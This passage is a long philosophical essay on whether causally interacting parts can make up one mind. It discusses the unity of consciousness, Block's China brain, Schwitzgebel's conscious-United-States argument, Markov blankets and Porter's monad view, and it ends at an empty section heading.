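# Nested minds and the unity of consciousness: can causal interaction make many parts into one mind?

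## What it means for a mind to be unified, and how the dispute arises

The unity of consciousness is the way a person's experiences at any one time are joined into a single experience. When a woman watches a friend talk, she sees a face and hears a voice. She could have either experience without the other by shutting her eyes or covering her ears, yet she seems to have one experience that includes both. Her brain processes the sight and the sound in different places. The visual areas are mostly at the back of the head and the auditory areas at the sides, and within vision, different groups of cells respond to colour, shape and motion. If the processing happens in so many places, what makes the result one experience, and what makes the person who has it one subject?

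Philosophers have argued about the unity of the mind since at least the seventeenth century. Descartes reported that he could find no parts in himself when he considered himself purely as a thinking thing. Everything material has parts, so he concluded that the mind is not material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) reports that Kant rejected this argument. It also reports that Hume, whose principles made the mind a bundle of perceptions, admitted in an appendix that he could not make everything in his account consistent, perhaps because consciousness seemed to be more than a bundle. The present dispute is about whether there could be nested minds, meaning minds that have other minds among their parts. It shares Descartes's concern with parts but does not depend on whether the mind is material.

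### Unity, binding and access

A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Seeing red and having a sore shoulder are conscious in this sense, but regulating one's blood pressure, as far as anyone can tell, is not. In this dispute, "consciousness" always means phenomenal consciousness, not wakefulness or intelligence. A subject is whatever has the experiences, so counting minds means counting subjects.

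Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, define phenomenal unity using the example of someone who looks at a book while in pain. There is something it is like for her to see the book (A) and something it is like for her to feel the pain (B). A and B are phenomenally unified if there is also something it is like for her to have both together, in a joint experience that contains, or "subsumes", them. Her total phenomenal state is the one that subsumes everything she is experiencing at that moment. Bayne and Chalmers's unity thesis is that, necessarily, any set of experiences a subject has at one time is unified in this way.

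The unity thesis claims that when someone is in conscious states A and B, the conjunction A-and-B is itself an experience. This can look empty because the person is obviously in both states, but two states can exist without anyone experiencing them together, as when one person smells coffee and another has a headache. Susan Hurley, a philosopher whom Bayne and Chalmers discuss, took seriously the possibility of partial unity, in which A and B are each unified with C but not with each other. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that partial unity is incoherent, though they say they are not certain that the unity thesis is true.

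If the unity thesis is true, two simultaneous experiences that are not unified cannot belong to the same subject, so a real break in phenomenal unity would mean more than one mind. But the thesis leaves open whether one experience could belong to two subjects at once, a small mind and a larger mind of which it is a part. Someone who believes in nested minds can therefore accept the unity thesis.

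Philosophers also disagree about what grounds phenomenal unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with two ways to explain why John and Mary are relatives. They both belong to the Jackson family, or an unbroken chain of parents and children links them. "Oneness-first" accounts resemble the first explanation, since they hold that experiences are unified by belonging to a single whole, either one encompassing experience or one subject. "Relation-first" accounts start from links between experiences and build the whole out of them. Critics of the oneness-first approach complain that it explains little. If any two things whatever make up some further thing, then being parts of one thing is trivial, and the account has to rely on an intuitive sense of a single field of experience, which is close to what it was meant to explain. Neither approach specifies what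 has to happen in a brain for unity to occur, so neither settles by itself whether causal interaction is enough.

Psychologists often use "unity" more narrowly, to mean the binding of features to a single object. When a person sees a red square beside a blue circle, different parts of the visual system may register the colours and the shapes, and the brain has to pair red with square and not with circle. Bayne and Chalmers divide this "binding problem" in two. The engineering problem is how the brain combines the information so that the person can report a red square. The other problem is why she experiences the redness and the squareness as belonging to one thing, and a complete answer to the engineering problem could leave this unexplained. Binding to a single object also can't unify a whole moment of experience. A person may see a friend's face, hear the friend's voice and feel a pain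 in her own shoulder in the same moment, and the pain isn't bound to the friend.

Two states are access-unified when a person can jointly report their contents, reason from them and use them to guide what she does. Bayne and Chalmers argue that access unity can fail while phenomenal unity holds, and their main example is an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed a grid of twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a small fraction of a second. After the letters vanished, a tone indicated which row to report. Subjects got 3.3 of the four letters right on average, whichever row it was. Since they did not know in advance which row they would have to report, they must have had about ten letters available. Yet when Sperling asked for the whole grid, they reported only 4.5 of the twelve letters on average.

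Bayne and Chalmers think each row was available for report but the rows together were not. Presumably there was still something it was like to see the whole grid, whether the letters looked sharp or hazy, so it would be odd to conclude that the subject had three disconnected visual experiences. Bayne and Chalmers allow that the subject may instead have had access to all the rows together for an instant and lost it by reporting. Their argument still holds in that case, because it requires only that a system could have access to each part without having access to all of them together, and nothing about such a system seems incoherent.

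Functional binding is a common name for combining information so that a system can use the pieces together, whether or not anything is experienced. An airline's booking system does this whenever it matches a passenger to a seat. If Bayne and Chalmers are right, functional binding and phenomenal unity are different, even if they nearly always occur together in healthy people. Whether a brain or a group pools information is then only indirect evidence of whether it has one mind or several.

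### Why minds might contain minds

Three ideas make nested minds look possible, and people often confuse them. The first is distributed computation, in which many separate units process information and influence one another by signals. Brains, ant colonies and data centres all do this. No unit needs to have all the information, and the output depends on which units signal to which others, and when.

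Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, whatever material fills that role. Pain, for example, might be the state that bodily damage causes and that makes a creature worry and pull away. If functionalism holds for consciousness, and a network of cells can fill the right roles, it is hard to see why a network of people could not. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Eric Schwitzgebel makes the related argument that materialists should take seriously the idea that the country has a stream of experience in addition to those of its members.

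Panpsychism is the view that consciousness, or something like it, belongs to the basic constituents of the world, so no special organisation is needed to produce it in the first place. Chalmers thinks the view is promising because it might respect the intuitions that lead people to dualism while still giving consciousness a place among physical causes. Since human beings have minds, panpsychists must hold that some larger minds arise from smaller ones, though they need not hold that every collection of conscious particles is itself conscious.

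How many nested minds are possible depends a good deal on one's theory of consciousness. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo writes that an identity theorist, who thinks that only certain kinds of brain can be conscious, may allow few ways for minds to join into new ones, while a panpsychist can allow a great many and some functionalists fall in between.

### James's twelve people and the combination problem

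The best-known argument against the idea that a mind can be made of other minds comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James was attacking the "mind-stuff" theory, which holds that a person's consciousness is made up of much smaller bits of mind. He imagined giving each of twelve people one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether they stand in a row or crowd together, he argued, and however hard each thinks of his own word, nobody thinks the whole sentence.

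The reason seems to be that thinking a sentence means having its words in mind together and in order. Each of the twelve people has only one word in mind, and moving them closer together doesn't change their thoughts. A bystander who heard every word in turn could think the whole sentence, but that thought would be in the bystander's mind, not the group's. James made the same point about feelings, in a passage that Goff names as the inspiration for much of the later debate. He argued that a hundred feelings stay the same however closely they are packed together, and that a feeling belonging to the group would have to be a hundred-and-first.

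This gives rise to the combination problem, the question of how several small subjects or experiences could make up one larger one. In the case of panpsychism, Chalmers asks how the experiences of things like quarks and photons combine to yield familiar human experience. Goff notes that Chalmers divides the problem into three parts: how multiple subjects could make one (subjective character), where the particular feel of human experience comes from (qualitative character), and how that experience gets its arrangement (structural character). The problem about subjects matters most for nested minds. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* calls this "subject-summing" problem especially troubling, and argues against Goff's and Miller's proposal that a special relation of "phenomenal bonding" could join small subjects into a large one.

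The twelve people in James's case stand in the same room, each with a word, but they do not interact. A functionalist would also predict that no group thought results, because functionalists think it would require organised interaction. As it stands, the case counts only against the idea that a bare collection of minds is a mind, which most defenders of nested minds do not believe.

Suppose instead that the twelve people can talk. If each whispers to his neighbour all the words he has heard so far and adds his own, only the twelfth person ends up thinking the whole sentence, not the group. In a harder version, they exchange signals that let the group answer questions about the sentence, although no member ever learns more than his own word. A functionalist may say that the group now understands the sentence. Someone on James's side will say that there are still twelve people with a word each,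 and that the signals have added only functional binding. The dispute is about this harder version, which James's original case does not settle.

The combination problem is also harder for some views than for others. A functionalist who thinks that neurons feel nothing has no small subjects to combine, and only has to explain how one subject arises from parts that are not subjects. In a group of people, the parts are subjects, but a functionalist can still deny that the group's experiences consist of its members' experiences, just as a company's debts need not consist of its employees' debts.

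### The boundary problem

If the right kind of causal interaction makes many parts into one mind, something must determine where one conscious subject ends, because causal links continue past the skull and any other boundary we might draw. This is called the boundary problem. In *System, Subsystem, Hive*, Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016) examine it for computational theories of consciousness, which explain experience by the computational structure of a system's activity.

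Fekete and colleagues think any such theory should supply a measure of consciousness, meaning a function that takes a system's activity and returns a number that rises as the system's experience gets richer. Their reason is that experience comes in degrees and disappears under anaesthesia. A good measure would also be useful in surgery, where about one anaesthetised patient in a thousand retains some awareness. But a measure that gives a high number for a waking brain will also give a high number for many other things.

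A brain without one particular neuron works almost exactly as the whole brain does, so if the whole brain passes a test for having a mind, the slightly smaller system should pass as well. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so leaving out a different one each time yields about 86 billion candidate minds in one head, and leaving out two or more at a time yields even more. Fekete and colleagues call this the system/subsystem problem.

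The measure may also give a high number for the brain together with physical additions that contribute nothing to whatever supports consciousness, such as a hat. This is called the embodiment problem. Finally, in the hive mind problem, an arbitrary collection of conscious systems, such as a group of people, counts as conscious because its members do.

A computational theorist can respond to the three cases in a few ways. She can give up on measuring consciousness, which for Fekete and colleagues amounts to giving up on a computational theory. She can accept all the extra minds. Fekete and colleagues reject this as unparsimonious, and add that all our intuitions and data suggest that consciousness arises only in single, embodied, indivisible minds. Their appeal to data is weakened by their own observation that nobody can inspect a mind directly from outside, and that to test a measure of awareness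 under anaesthesia one must question the patient after she wakes. A subsystem of her brain cannot answer separately, so we would expect no reports from subsystems whether or not they are conscious.

The remaining option is to restrict how the measure applies. One could compute it for every subset of a system's elements and look for peaks. A healthy brain should have a single peak covering most of it, while the brain of a split-brain patient, in which surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, might have two. Fekete and colleagues regard this as ad hoc. They prefer to look for "systemic" properties, which distinguish a whole from its parts and from mere aggregates, however an observer describes them. They require this independence because a system's experience cannot depend on somebody else's interpretation of it. Part of their method is to ask whether a subsystem, considered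 apart from the rest, would have different dynamics from those it has within the whole.

Solving one of these two problems tends to make the other harder. To answer James, a believer in nested minds wants a relation that can make many things into one, and causal interaction is the obvious candidate. But interaction is nearly everywhere, and the more readily it makes minds, the more minds the believer has to accept or explain away.

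Philosophers and scientists have given three main answers. The first is that suitably organised causal interaction is enough to make a mind, so minds can contain smaller minds and help make up larger ones. Mitchell Porter, who rejects this view, calls it "minds made of minds". The second answer, Porter's own, is that interaction produces only a system of distinct things that affect one another, whereas a conscious mind must have ontological unity, which means being one thing whose parts are aspects of the whole. The third is that both accounts are wrong, because minds do not nest and do not need ontological unity.

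## The case for minds within minds

The usual argument for nested minds has three premises. None of them involves panpsychism or requires small experiences to add up to a large one.

1. A system has a mind if its parts interact in the right organised way.
2. Large units, including people, can interact in that way.
3. People keep their own minds while they serve as parts of a larger system.
4. So a mind can have other minds among its parts.

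The claim about organisation is half of functionalism applied to consciousness. The argument requires the right organisation to be enough for a mind, but does not require every mind to have it. The claim that people could supply the organisation rests on the idea that many different kinds of thing can fill the same causal role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea attracts materialists because of a problem with the main rival to functionalism. That rival identifies each type of mental state with a type of neural state, which seems to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our sensations.

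In ordinary cases it is hard to deny that people keep their minds when they become parts of something, since musicians stay conscious when they join an orchestra. An opponent could still make an exception to the claim about organisation by holding that no system with conscious parts has a mind of its own, but she would need to justify that exception.

### The nation of China

The best-known example of people serving as the parts of a mind comes from *The China Brain*, an extract from the philosopher Ned Block's paper *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block meant it as an objection to functionalism.

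Block's immediate target was a version of functionalism that describes a mind by a machine table. For every combination of an internal state and an input, the table gives an output and the next state. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its starting state, a dime gets a Coke and leaves the state unchanged, while a nickel gets nothing and moves the machine into a second state. In the second state, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the start. The table specifies only what leads to the two states and what they lead to, not what they are made of. According to machine functionalists, a vastly larger table describes a person, and each of her mental states is one of the states in it.

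The Coke table has four entries, so four people could run it if each followed one rule. Block imagines the Chinese government agreeing to run a human mind this way for an hour. Each of a billion citizens has a two-way radio and a single rule. One citizen's rule might be to send output 191 and change the state to M when the current state is G and input 17 arrives. Satellites display the current state to everyone in China, and radio connects the system to an artificial body. The body then behaves just as a person with that mind would, although no citizen needs to know what it is doing.

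Functionalism seems to imply that this system has the person's mental states, including her pains. Block thought there was at least a prima facie doubt whether there is anything it is like to be the system. He charged functionalism with "liberalism", which is ascribing minds to things that lack them. He argued that any version of functionalism that avoids liberalism is guilty of "chauvinism", which is denying minds to things that have them.

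People who retell the example often have each citizen play a neuron instead of an entry in a table, which greatly reduces the number of people needed. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that an adequate table for a human mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. Nobody can picture a crowd that large, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable. In the neuron version, a billion people would each need to play about 86 neurons. This version is also a better example of distributed computation, because many citizens act at once and signal to one another, whereas most citizens in Block's version do nothing until their one rule applies.

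Block answers the objection that the system would be too slow by asking us to imagine aliens whom we could understand only through time-lapse film. We would not deny that they had minds just because they were slow. A more serious objection is that brains don't look like promising places for experience either. Block accepts this, but points out that we know brains can have experiences because we have brains and have experiences, and we know nothing similar about nations. We also can't infer pain as the best explanation of why the system's body screams. We already know that it screams because the citizens are following a table that somebody designed to imitate a person.

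Block's argument is therefore about the burden of proof. He accepts that it would fail if someone found an independent reason to believe the system has a mind, or a way to explain away the absurdity.

In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (2015), Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and suffering, accepts the conclusion that Block found absurd. He calls the China brain one of the clearest cases of minds within minds for a functionalist. The citizens stay conscious while they relay signals, so there are at least two layers of consciousness, one inside the other. Tomasik adds that the collective brain's consciousness differs from that of any citizen, so counting only one layer would leave out the other.

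None of this answers Block, who agrees with Tomasik about what functionalism implies but disagrees about whether to give it up. The example shows that functionalists should accept that nested minds are possible, but it gives other people no reason to accept this.

The example is also a rather weak case of nesting, because the citizens are conscious parts of the system but their consciousness plays no role in how it works. If we replaced every citizen with a simple relay that followed the same rule, the table would run as before, and a functionalist would count the collective mind as unchanged. James's objection about the hundred feelings therefore doesn't apply, since nobody is claiming that the citizens' feelings add up to anything. For the same reason, the example does not help a panpsychist with the combination problem.

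### Rabbits, aliens and the United States

Block asked for an independent reason to think a group could have a mind. Eric Schwitzgebel tries to supply one in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (drafted in 2012, published in 2015). He starts from two beliefs he expects most materialists to hold already. They are that rabbits are conscious and that aliens who talked and behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked quite differently. It would be strange if, of all the intelligent creatures in a vast universe, only those with neurons like ours had experiences.

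He then invents aliens to weaken a prejudice he calls "contiguism", the assumption that a conscious thing must be in one piece. The supersquids of Sirius have a thousand tentacles, which contain most of the brain. Their nerves carry light instead of electrochemical signals. Because light also travels through water, a supersquid can detach its limbs and send them across the sea while still thinking as a single animal. Supersquids write books about their emotions and dreams, and they report a single stream of experience.

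In Schwitzgebel's story, the antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and small nervous system. The insects' interactions produce everything the anthead does, including talking and enjoying Shakespeare, though no individual insect knows anything about Shakespeare. Antheads think about ten times more slowly than humans do. They settle on Earth, join companies and hold political office, and ordinary people take it for granted that they are conscious.

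These aliens avoid one of Block's objections. Nobody designed an anthead to imitate a human being, so when it describes its inner life, we can't dismiss the description as a copy of ours. If its insects are conscious as well, it is a mind made of ten million minds. I think this is a better case for nesting than the nation of China, though it too shows only what might be possible.

Schwitzgebel next argues that a scattered being need not be very intelligent to be conscious. If supersquids exist, they presumably have simpler relatives. He describes "squidbits", which have scattered brains like the supersquids' but are only about as intelligent as rabbits. Whatever justifies us in extending consciousness from people to rabbits should also justify extending it from supersquids to squidbits. A group no more intelligent than a rabbit therefore becomes a candidate for consciousness.

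The United States is such a group. Schwitzgebel asks us to look at it the way a planet-sized alien might, as a concrete thing with people among its parts. He then goes through the properties that materialists tend to cite to explain what is special about brains.

One consideration is the quantity of information that the parts exchange. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and each eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. If 1/300 of the stimulation of those cells carries information from one person to another, that is also about 10^14 connections. The comparison is loose, because it counts light from a tiled floor as information from the person who laid the tiles. Schwitzgebel also cites internet traffic of about 6 × 10^13 bits per second, but that figure is worldwide. He does not think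 an error of a few orders of magnitude would matter much, since a mouse manages with fewer than 10^8 neurons.

A large quantity of information isn't enough to make a mind, since a huge download is not one. Materialists usually also require that a system use its information to pursue goals and respond flexibly to its surroundings. The United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 at many levels of government and society, and its army goes around mountains in its path. Materialists may require self-monitoring too, as when the Census Bureau counts the population and the Pentagon keeps track of the army. Some require internal states with the right causal roles. When a spy camera produced an image of Osama bin Laden's compound, the image set off a chain of states within and between people that could end in a decision to send a strike team. Others think a mind needs a history that gives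 its states their meaning, and the United States has a long history of dealing with other countries and with its environment.

In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, a later reply to a critic, Schwitzgebel (2016) says his claim is that the United States meets all plausible materialist criteria for consciousness.

Several philosophers have proposed criteria for consciousness that a country would not meet. Chris Eliasmith and Andy Clark suggest that consciousness requires fast, synchronised signalling of a kind that occurs only inside the head. Schwitzgebel replies that this may be true of animals on Earth, but sees no reason why a large, slow creature could not be conscious. Fred Dretske objected that the country's internal states represent things only because conscious people give them their meaning, much as a column of mercury measures temperature only because we use it as a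 thermometer. Schwitzgebel answers that we are outside the thermometer, whereas citizens are parts of the country. Daniel Dennett thought that calling the country conscious would be more misleading than false, because it is organised so differently from a person. Schwitzgebel agrees that we should not assume a nation's anger feels anything like ours.

A materialist could avoid the conclusion by holding that nobody is conscious, that very few things are, or that consciousness requires neurons. Schwitzgebel thinks each of these is at least as hard to believe as a conscious nation, and requiring neurons would also mean that his aliens are not conscious. A materialist could instead adopt an anti-nesting principle, under which no conscious thing can have conscious parts. *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) examines this option.

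Schwitzgebel argues only that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true, and he calls his argument "conditional and gappy". A reader who finds that conclusion incredible could treat it as evidence against materialism. Schwitzgebel suspects that every well-developed theory of the mind has some bizarre consequence. He says the most conservative way to read the paper is as a challenge to find a criterion for consciousness that includes people and the more plausible aliens but leaves out the United States.

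The argument is stronger for the antheads than for the country. We believe the antheads are conscious partly because they describe experiences of their own, and no insect in their heads could have composed those descriptions. But conscious officials write the State Department's announcements that the United States is outraged, and it isn't clear that we need a further subject to explain them. A rabbit's behaviour can't be explained in this way, because none of its neurons knows what a fox is. Schwitzgebel takes no position on whether a nation's attitudes reduce to those of its members, and notes that a person's attitudes may reduce to something else without being unreal. This is a fair defence of national attitudes, but it does less to show that anyone besides the citizens feels them.

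### From two layers to every subsystem

Tomasik cites Schwitzgebel's argument and asks whether, if the United States is conscious, each state, city, street and household is conscious too. He also asks whether a corporate merger reduces the number of conscious beings, and whether, in the China case, the country without one inessential citizen would be another collective mind. This is the same system/subsystem problem that Fekete and colleagues responded to by looking for a property that only the real whole has. Tomasik instead concludes that the lines we draw around minds are artificial.

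Tomasik draws on Dennett's view that there is no single place in the brain where consciousness happens. Many events occur in different places and at different times, and their interaction produces what we call a stream of consciousness. If so, Tomasik argues, there is no principled division between an agent and its environment. He also discusses global workspace theory, which holds that brain processes compete for attention and that the winner becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of the theory usually call the losing processes unconscious, but Tomasik thinks this division is artificial too, and that some of these processes may deserve to count as little minds.

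Tomasik holds that any part of the universe has at least a little consciousness of some kind. He calls this view "functionalist panpsychism" because he reaches it from functionalism, by treating consciousness as something any physical process can have to some degree.

Tomasik's step from the fuzzy boundaries of consciousness to its presence everywhere is doubtful. No single hair separates the bald from the not bald, but it does not follow that someone with a full head of hair is slightly bald. A functionalist could hold that consciousness needs some fairly elaborate organisation, such as global broadcasting or self-monitoring, and accept borderline cases while denying that a cubic centimetre of air is one of them. Tomasik's conclusion also requires the claim that the relevant functions occur everywhere to some degree, which a functionalist is free to reject.

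Tomasik's conclusion also undermines the example he began with. If the boundaries between minds are only convenient lines, then "two layers" is one convenient description of the China brain among many. He recognises this, and it complicates his attempt to add up the welfare of different beings.

### Brain rhythms at several scales

Some scientists have proposed that nesting is part of how ordinary brains work. In *Hierarchical consciousness*, Riddle and Schooler (2024) call their proposal the Nested Observer Windows model. An observer window is a system, limited in space and time, in which information comes together. Neurons and functional regions of the cortex are both observer windows, and an "apex" window at the top of the hierarchy spans much of the brain. Riddle and Schooler compare the arrangement to a mosaic in which every tile is itself a mosaic.

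Three patterns in the brain's electrical activity define the model. Within a window, activity in the parts rises and falls together with no delay, a pattern called synchrony. Two windows at the same level exchange information through coherence, in which their rhythms line up for a while with a steady delay between them. Windows at different levels communicate through cross-frequency coupling, in which a slow rhythm in the larger window goes together with changes in a faster rhythm in the smaller one.

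A common form of this coupling relates the phase of the slow rhythm (how far it has got through its cycle) to the amplitude, or strength, of the fast one. With $\theta_t$ for the slow rhythm's phase at moment $t$ and $M_t$ for the fast rhythm's amplitude, the measure over $N$ moments is

$$PAC = \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} M_t \, e^{i\theta_t} \right|$$

Each term is like an arrow whose direction gives the slow phase and whose length gives the fast amplitude. If the fast rhythm is equally strong throughout the slow cycle, the arrows point in all directions and cancel out. If it is stronger at one point in the cycle, the longest arrows point in similar directions and the total is large.

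Riddle and Schooler suggest that coupling between delta rhythms (2–4 cycles per second) and beta rhythms (15–30) helps turn a simple intention into detailed movement. For example, when a pianist decides to play a phrase, lower windows work out what her muscles must do. Coupling between theta rhythms (4–8) and gamma rhythms (50–200) may help carry perceptual detail upwards. They cite an experiment that gives some support for a causal role. Researchers passed a weak alternating current through people's heads, aimed at the prefrontal cortex, and a combined theta–gamma pattern improved working memory more than either rhythm alone.

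The apex should be slower than the regions beneath it, because it has to gather the results of many of their cycles. Riddle and Schooler estimate its rate at between 0.1 and 1 cycle per second, perhaps one cycle every five seconds. Eight speech sounds of 125 milliseconds each could then form a one-second sentence within a single cycle. They think we don't notice how slow the apex is because the contents that reach it come from faster windows.

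This nesting would be more substantial than in the nation of China thought experiment, because a summary of each lower window's results appears in the window above. In the thought experiment, no citizen's thoughts appear in the collective mind.

The model leaves open whether the lower windows experience anything. Riddle and Schooler describe three possibilities. Consciousness might exist only at the apex, in every window above some threshold of complexity, or in every window, in which case you are the one at the top. Only the last two would give us nested minds. They also say that the electrical signals may be necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Still, they write that every window has its own "theater" and that a brain contains many "cognitive streams", which a reader can easily take to mean that the windows have experiences. The stimulation experiment supports functional binding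 between levels, which could occur whether or not the lower levels feel anything.

One of the tests they suggest involves people with dissociative identity disorder, in whom distinct personalities seem to share a body. An experimenter could ask one personality to remember a string of digits while another counts backwards. These tasks normally interfere with each other, so a lack of interference would, they think, favour parallel streams of consciousness. It would certainly suggest separate processing. But two computers can do two tasks without interference, so the result would be evidence of two subjects only if we already had reason to think that each process was conscious.

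Another test uses integrated information, or Φ, a measure of how much of a system's causal structure disappears when one cuts the system into parts. If the ratio of Φ between one level and the next stayed roughly constant across all levels, Riddle and Schooler would take that to favour consciousness in every window. They would take a sudden change at some level to favour a threshold. But a constant ratio would show only that information is integrated in much the same way at every level. Someone who thinks that only the apex is conscious could accept that result and deny that integration determines which levels are conscious. Riddle and Schooler admit that, because consciousness is subjective, it may never be possible to settle where it resides.

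*The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* sets out a related theory, that shared resonance can combine small conscious entities into larger ones. The paper also concedes that even if resonating systems bind together as the theory predicts, it does not follow that every resonating structure is conscious.

### Cells, tissues and Markov blankets

The biologist Michael Levin applies the idea of nesting to the whole body, and describes cells and tissues as agents with goals. If someone cuts a flatworm in two, each piece regrows what it lacks and then stops. The tissue behaves as though it had a target shape and corrected itself until it reached that shape. On this account, single cells pursue small goals, such as keeping their internal chemistry within limits, and together they pursue a larger goal that belongs to the tissue and not to any one cell.

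This is a claim about agency. A thermostat also has a goal, in the modest sense that it corrects towards a target, but few people think it feels the cold. A tissue is far more flexible, since it can reach its target from many starting points, but flexibility alone does not show that a tissue has experiences. To show that, we would need a further premise linking agency, or some degree of it, to experience.

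Karl Friston and his colleagues describe nested systems with a statistical idea, the Markov blanket. Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2023), in *The inner screen model of consciousness*, with Friston among them, define it as a boundary that separates a thing from its environment and also connects the two. Let $\mu$ stand for the states inside the thing, $\eta$ for the states outside and $b$ for the states of the blanket. The blanket makes the inside and the outside conditionally independent:

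$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\, p(\eta \mid b)$$

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can't learn anything more about the inside by studying the outside. The two sides still influence each other, but only through the blanket. Its sensory states affect the inside without the inside affecting them, and its active states affect the outside without the outside affecting them. In a simple model of a neuron, the voltages where it receives signals are sensory states, and the voltages where it sends them on are active states.

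According to Friston's free energy principle, anything that keeps a Markov blanket for long enough will look as if it were forming and updating beliefs about its surroundings. The "as if" matters because the principle only allows a scientist to describe the thing's internal states as encoding probabilities about what lies outside. Ramstead and colleagues say that the principle applies far beyond the systems we would intuitively regard as conscious.

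Markov blankets nest easily. When two components come together, the parts of their blankets that still face the outside form a blanket for the pair, and the surface where they touch becomes an internal boundary. Ramstead and colleagues find blankets around synapses, neurons, small circuits, brain regions and whole networks. If having a blanket were enough for having a mind, a brain would contain many minds.

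Ramstead and colleagues conclude that not all Markov blankets are sentient. They build on the inner screen hypothesis, proposed earlier by Fields, Glazebrook and Levin. The "screen" is a blanket inside a system, treated as a surface on which one part writes information and another part reads it. According to the hypothesis, any consciousness that involves even short-term memory requires at least one such screen, so a conscious system must have at least two separable parts. Ramstead and colleagues note that every organism, even a single-celled one, has compartments of this kind.

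The hypothesis states only a necessary condition for being a subject, so meeting it does not show that a cell in the body is one. Fields and his colleagues also suggest something bolder, that consciousness may simply be information encoded on an internal screen. That would make cells conscious, but it assumes the link between information and experience that the argument needs to establish, and the mathematics of Markov blankets does not establish it.

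Ramstead and colleagues add stricter conditions. The relevant blanket must be the innermost one, with internal states so densely connected that no further blanket divides them. Its active states must also change how other parts of the brain affect one another, not merely send them signals. They think that groups of brainstem cells that control arousal and attention do this in the brain. They illustrate the link between attention and experience with breathing and heartbeat. The brain monitors both, but we usually feel only our breathing. They explain this by saying that we can attend to the effects of breathing but normally not to those of our heartbeat.

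On this model, most of the nested levels in a brain support consciousness without being conscious themselves. Ramstead and colleagues say there must be at least one innermost screen, which allows for more than one, but they do not claim that every level has a mind.

No further blanket is supposed to divide the innermost part, but that part consists of neurons, each of which has its own blanket. Ramstead and colleagues respond that the internal states cannot be divided further "at the scale in question". But if each scale is considered separately, a single cell or a large group of people might also have an undivided core at its own scale. Whether it counted as conscious would then depend on what its active states do, and on whether something other than a brain could do the same job.

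If the innermost screen makes a system conscious, they also ask, why isn't the conscious being the small part behind that screen, instead of the person around it? They answer that consciousness seems to consist in the inner part, while the surrounding levels allow such a part to exist. So although their model starts with blankets inside blankets, it places consciousness in a part of the brain that they treat as undivided.

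## The case that a mind must be a single thing and not a system

Mitchell Porter, who has written about physics and consciousness for years on the discussion forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that parts become a real whole by interacting persistently. He names the schools of thought around Levin and Friston as current examples of this idea, and he thinks that models built from signalling cells and Markov blankets start from the wrong kind of relation.

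### Unities and systems

According to Porter, the world consists of unities that affect one another. Most are very simple and correspond to something like particles. A few have become highly complex, and a waking state of consciousness is an extremely complex one. Interactions between unities bind them into systems, and those systems into larger systems. Brains, ant colonies and the United States are all systems in this sense. Porter denies that any system is conscious, because a system is a plurality and consciousness always belongs to a single unity. On this view, a brain as a whole feels nothing, and the person is a single unity somewhere inside it that has the experiences.

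Porter (2009), in *How to think like a quantum monadologist*, calls these unities "monads", after Leibniz. A monad is an elementary thing, without spatial parts, that can have mental states. Porter thinks a conscious state needs a minimum of internal structure, which the simplest monads lack, though he leaves open whether they have some minimal perception. He also accepts that the brain has a "Cartesian theater", which Dennett denies, where the parts of an experience are all present together.

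Porter's monad is physical, forms as the brain develops and has no life apart from the body, so he does not mean it as a soul. He thinks physics describes the structure and behaviour of things but leaves out what some of them are like in themselves. He therefore reverses the usual materialist proposal that seeing red is really some colourless physical process, and says that something physicists know only through mathematics is really someone's seeing red.

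He counts monads with an idea from quantum mechanics, that a thing is whatever has a state of its own. Take three qubits, the quantum counterparts of a computer's bits, in the joint state

$$|011\rangle + |101\rangle + |110\rangle$$

Each term gives a value for the three qubits in order. If only one term is real, as people who believe in a single world usually assume, then each qubit has a definite value and there are three things. But we can also write the state as

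$$(|01\rangle + |10\rangle)\,|1\rangle + |110\rangle$$

Suppose that reality is the part before the last plus sign. The third qubit then has the value 1. The other two have opposite values, but neither has a definite value by itself. Only the pair, which physicists call entangled, has a complete state. Porter says the three qubits make up two things, a monad made from the pair and a simpler monad. A self would be like the pair, but vastly larger.

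### The face of a cube

Porter compares an element of a conscious state to the face of a cube. A face is part of a cube, but a cube isn't six faces that act on one another, and a face can't exist without a solid that it belongs to. He then says the comparison is far too weak. The face is a square, and that square could exist without the cube, though it would no longer be a face. Porter evidently wants the elements of an experience to depend on the whole for their existence.

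Porter's remarks about colour give a better example. He points out that a square is made of four line segments, each of which could exist without the others. The hue, saturation and intensity of a colour are instead aspects of one thing, since there can't be intensity of colour without a colour.

The difference between the two examples matters because a functionalist can accept the cube example. She thinks a neural event is a pain because of its role in a larger system. The same event in a laboratory dish would not be a pain, just as a square on its own is not a face. If experiences depended on their wholes only in the way faces depend on cubes, a system of interacting parts could fully provide that dependence.

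Porter does not set out his argument in steps, but it seems to go like this:

1. Causal relations hold between distinct things, each of which could exist without the other.
2. The elements of an experience are not distinct in that way, because each depends for its existence on the whole.
3. So causal relations alone do not make many elements into one experience.
4. A system is many distinct things joined only by causal relations.
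5. So no experience is a state of a system.

### Are the elements of an experience distinct?

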